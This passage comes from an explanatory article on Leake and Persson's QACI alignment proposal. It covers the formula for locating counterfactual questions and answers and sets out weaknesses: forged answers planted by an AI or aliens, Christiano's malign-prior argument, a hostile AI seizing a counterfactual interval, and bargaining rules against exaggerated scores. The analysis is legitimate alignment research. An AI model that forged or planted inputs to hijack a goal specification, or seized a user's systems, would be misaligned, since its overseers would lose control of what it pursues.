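
F(state with q, state with μ₂) > F(state with μ₂, state with q),

where F(x, y) is again the share of mass that y has among the futures of x. In Leake's dialogue, a character calls this "a bit hacky". The more obvious approach would sample q from the future of one observation and the past of the other, but the location function already looks for the earliest match in whatever distribution it receives.

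The formula finds the answer by a further search through the futures of the world-state where Cindy has received the new question. The answer has to carry the signature described earlier, which a function called ExpensiveHash computes from the answer and the question. Plain-text copies of the definition give the signature's length as "231", which is almost certainly 2³¹ with the superscript lost. Leake and Persson remark that if this length is not enough, no larger manageable size would be either, which would be an odd claim about 231 bits.

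These rules change the result of the example. If μ₁ is at time 5 and μ₂ is at time 25, the question at time 10 passes and the one at time 50 fails, but both answers to the first question remain. The definition weights a state n steps into the future in proportion to 1/(n + 1)², so the answer at time 20 gets 0.20/121 and the answer at time 60 gets 0.12/2601. The planted answer keeps about 2.7% of the total weight, whereas the original filter would have given it zero.

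The definition enforces the order of q and μ₂ as a proxy for the order of q and G. It also puts r at a later step than q, although F as proposed does not check that the question influenced the answer. The formula no longer requires r to precede G and only gives earlier answers more weight. One reason may be that r belongs to a counterfactual world, which does not contain the AI launched in the real world. The formula would therefore have to find a counterfactual AI to compare with the counterfactual answer.

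### The complete location formula

All four searches use the same function, Loc. Leake and Persson write it in a notation of their own. As an ordinary sum, it is

Loc(α, δ, b, ξ)(γ) = Σ K(f, g | ξ) · δ(ω) · 2⁻ⁿ · SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) / [R(g, (b′, τ)) + R(f, g(b′, τ))]

The sum runs over all f, g, ω, τ and b′ that meet these conditions:

- f(ω) = (b, τ), and no other world-state in which f finds b has a higher δ than ω;
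- f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ) for every string b″ of n bits;
- γ(b″) = g(b″, τ) for every such string.

The inputs are the initial state of the universe α, a distribution δ over the world-states to search, the blob b of n bits, and the location prior ξ. The output is the weight of one counterfactual insertion function, γ.

As before, K is the simplicity of the two programs given ξ, SimilarPasts is the score for a shared past, and R is running time. The new term, δ(ω), is the mass of the world-state in which f finds the blob. The factor 2⁻ⁿ turns the sum over all replacement blobs b′ into an average.

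The first condition guards against later copies. Mass declines with time, so for each pair of programs the formula should keep only the earliest world-state that contains the blob. If f finds Cindy's question on her laptop at time 10, and the AI later writes the same gigabyte into the same memory, the formula does not count the second copy for f.

The definition misstates this condition because Leake and Persson list τ among the variables of the sum. Taken literally, this means that the formula compares only world-states with the same τ. But τ describes everything outside the blob, so two moments in the history of the universe will hardly ever share it. Each world-state would then be the earliest with its τ, and the condition would exclude nothing. Their explanation makes clear that they intend to compare all the world-states where f finds b, as in the version above.

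### Forgeries that the time condition misses

Even when it works as intended, the condition compares only copies that the same pair of programs finds. If an AI carves Cindy's question into a row of identical moons, locating that copy requires a different f, and the carved copy is the earliest one the new f can find. The condition therefore doesn't exclude it, and the formula can favor the original only by giving it more weight.

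The time penalty then has almost no effect. The search for μ₁ starts from the beginning of the universe, about 13.8 billion years ago. If every year takes the same number of steps, the penalty makes the mass of a forgery created a million years after Cindy's day less than 0.02% smaller than the original's. Under the simplicity measure that Leake and Persson suggest, each bit saved in the description multiplies the weight by four, so a forgery whose location takes ten fewer bits to describe gets about a million times more weight.

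The order of the observations does not help against this, because a careful forger would copy μ₁, q and μ₂ in the right order. The original filter would have rejected the whole set, since all of it comes after the first G.

Planted answers have a further advantage because the formula looks for one exact answer at a time. Its preference for the earliest match therefore applies only among copies of the same answer. Cindy's reply and a forged reply are different strings, so this preference can't favor one over the other, and only the decline in mass separates them.

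Suppose Cindy replies after one day, and from the tenth day an AI writes one forged reply a day into the same part of her computer's memory. The forgeries can all define the same scoring function and still be different strings, as "1 + 1" and "2" are. Other things being equal, they have total weight

1/10² + 1/11² + 1/12² + … ≈ 0.105

relative to Cindy's reply. At ten forgeries a day they would roughly match it, and at a thousand a day they would outweigh it a hundred to one.

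Cryptographic signing rules out accidental strings and means that every forgery needs a new signature, though a commenter under the definitions could not see any purpose in it. Leake and Persson require ExpensiveHash to be too hard for the AI to compute by any trick, yet easy enough for people to compute outside the AI. They suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to classical ones. Cindy would then need access to a quantum computer to sign her replies.

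But the AI's single action will probably be to build a more capable AI, which need not run on classical hardware. An ordinary digital signature relies on a secret key, which a forger lacks however much computing power they have, but ExpensiveHash has no key. The first counterfactual question is a short public text padded with zeros, so anyone with enough computing power can sign any answer to it.

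### Forgers in other worlds

A reader of Cindy's story raised the strongest form of the objection about aliens. In a large enough multiverse, for every possible string of data, some Cindy produces it and aliens somewhere fake the whole scenario with it, so making the data long and personal would not stop them. Leake was not confident either, and suggested entangling the answer with a unique, randomly generated key. The definition includes the signature but not the random key.

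The objection is weak if the aliens try the strings one after another. There are so many possible gigabyte files that the right one would usually turn up too late to have more than negligible weight, even if weights decline slowly.

Quantum branching gives them a faster method. They can toss a quantum coin for each bit of the file and build their fake around the result. For a 20-bit question, about one in a million of their branches contains the right string. But Cindy's file is random too, so her computer also produces that string in only about one in a million of her branches. Lengthening the file reduces both shares equally, so although a longer file protects against accidental copies within Cindy's branch, it doesn't protect against this method.

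The observations should give better protection. Human history makes the text of Wikipedia far more likely than coin tosses do, so aliens who relied on coins would lose most of their weight. The aliens might do better by simulating civilisations like ours until one writes the same encyclopedia. Leake lists this kind of forgery as an open problem and asks for help from somebody who understands physics better.

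One idea is to make the observation a map that fetches pages from the internet when the AI consults them. Instead of one fixed file, a forger might then have to reproduce whatever the AI could look up. Connecting the AI to the internet creates obvious security problems, and a character in the dialogue thinks they probably make the idea unviable.

The worry about aliens resembles an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about the universal prior, the weighting used in Solomonoff induction. Some short programs compute universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings may realise that others elsewhere use this prior to make decisions. They can then write data in a place that a short program would read as its output, matching what the others have observed so far but changing the predictions when something important depends on them. Because they can choose a place that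 is easy to describe and concentrate on important decisions, their predictions might outweigh those of the program that computes the true world.

QACI draws on the set of all programs for its worlds, priors and locations, and each draw gives such agents a chance to interfere. Leake acknowledged this in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* and tended to favour solutions from decision theory, which the plan leaves the counterfactual user to work out. But Leake also suspected that the system could go wrong earlier, when the weights determine which programs have any influence.

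### A hostile AI inside the interval

No rule about order can exclude a reply from an AI that somebody launches during Cindy's counterfactual day. If the AI seizes her computer and writes the reply, that reply comes after the question and before G, just as a genuine one would, and it may come sooner than Cindy's own.

If each interval carried an independent risk of one in a million, a chain of a million intervals would have a 63% chance of at least one such takeover. The risks are unlikely to be independent, because every round replays the same day. Most rounds should be safe if nobody in the world is close to building such an AI on that date, but many are in danger if somebody is. Leake conceded that the thousand parallel Cindys would probably not help, because a hostile AI could hack them. Making intervals resistant to such takeovers is still an open task in the dialogue.

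Cindy could also cause this problem herself, because her reply can request computations of any size, and a large enough computation might contain a dangerous agent. In an undated comment, Leake suggests that the counterfactual researchers not use this capability until they have proved that the computations they run are safe.

### Bargaining with the forgers

If some planted answers will always get through, the remaining defence is to limit their effect. The definition combines the scoring functions from all locations. The simplest way to do this is a weighted average, but that rewards exaggeration. Suppose Cindy's function has weight 0.6 and scores action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.8. A planted function has weight 0.4 and scores B slightly higher than A, at 0.6 to 0.5. A wins by 0.74 to 0.72. If the forger instead scores A at 0 and B at 1, B wins by 0.88 to 0.54.

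Leake and Persson therefore consider replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule from a forum writer called Diffractor. A bargaining rule treats the scoring functions as parties that must agree on a joint choice. Rose is meant to resist threats, so that a party can't gain by committing to outcomes that the others score very low. Leake and Persson mark this part of the definition as tentative. The dialogue also suggests giving less weight to extreme scores, or giving each function a limited number of votes to distribute among the actions.

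Rose would not identify the forgers, and a fair bargain still gives more to parties with more weight. Rose could protect Cindy's answer from a minority of hostile ones, but if forgeries held 99% of the weight, she would be bargaining for the remaining 1%. Leake and Persson also wondered whether using a utility function over worlds, instead of scores for actions, might lead the AI to disregard hijacked simulations because it could steer little of the future from inside them. They did not see how to make this work.

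### Work since 2023

In its founding statement, Orthogonal called QACI its "foremost agenda for the moment" and expected significant progress within months to years. In April 2026, the definitions with Persson were still the newest QACI work among the posts shown on Leake's LessWrong profile.

A later post listed there, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, returns to Christiano's problem. Leake calls malignancy in the prior "a strong crux" of designing goals for AI. An AI needs a source of hypotheses, and Leake describes the Solomonoff prior as "famously malign". The other sources Leake considers are Levin search, which also penalises programs for the logarithm of their running time, and the prior implicit in neural networks. With reservations, Leake also mentions leaving parts of the prior undetermined and choosing the action whose worst case is best.

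As of March 2026, Leake's Alignment Forum profile still listed the role as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, working on agent foundations, and did not mention QACI.
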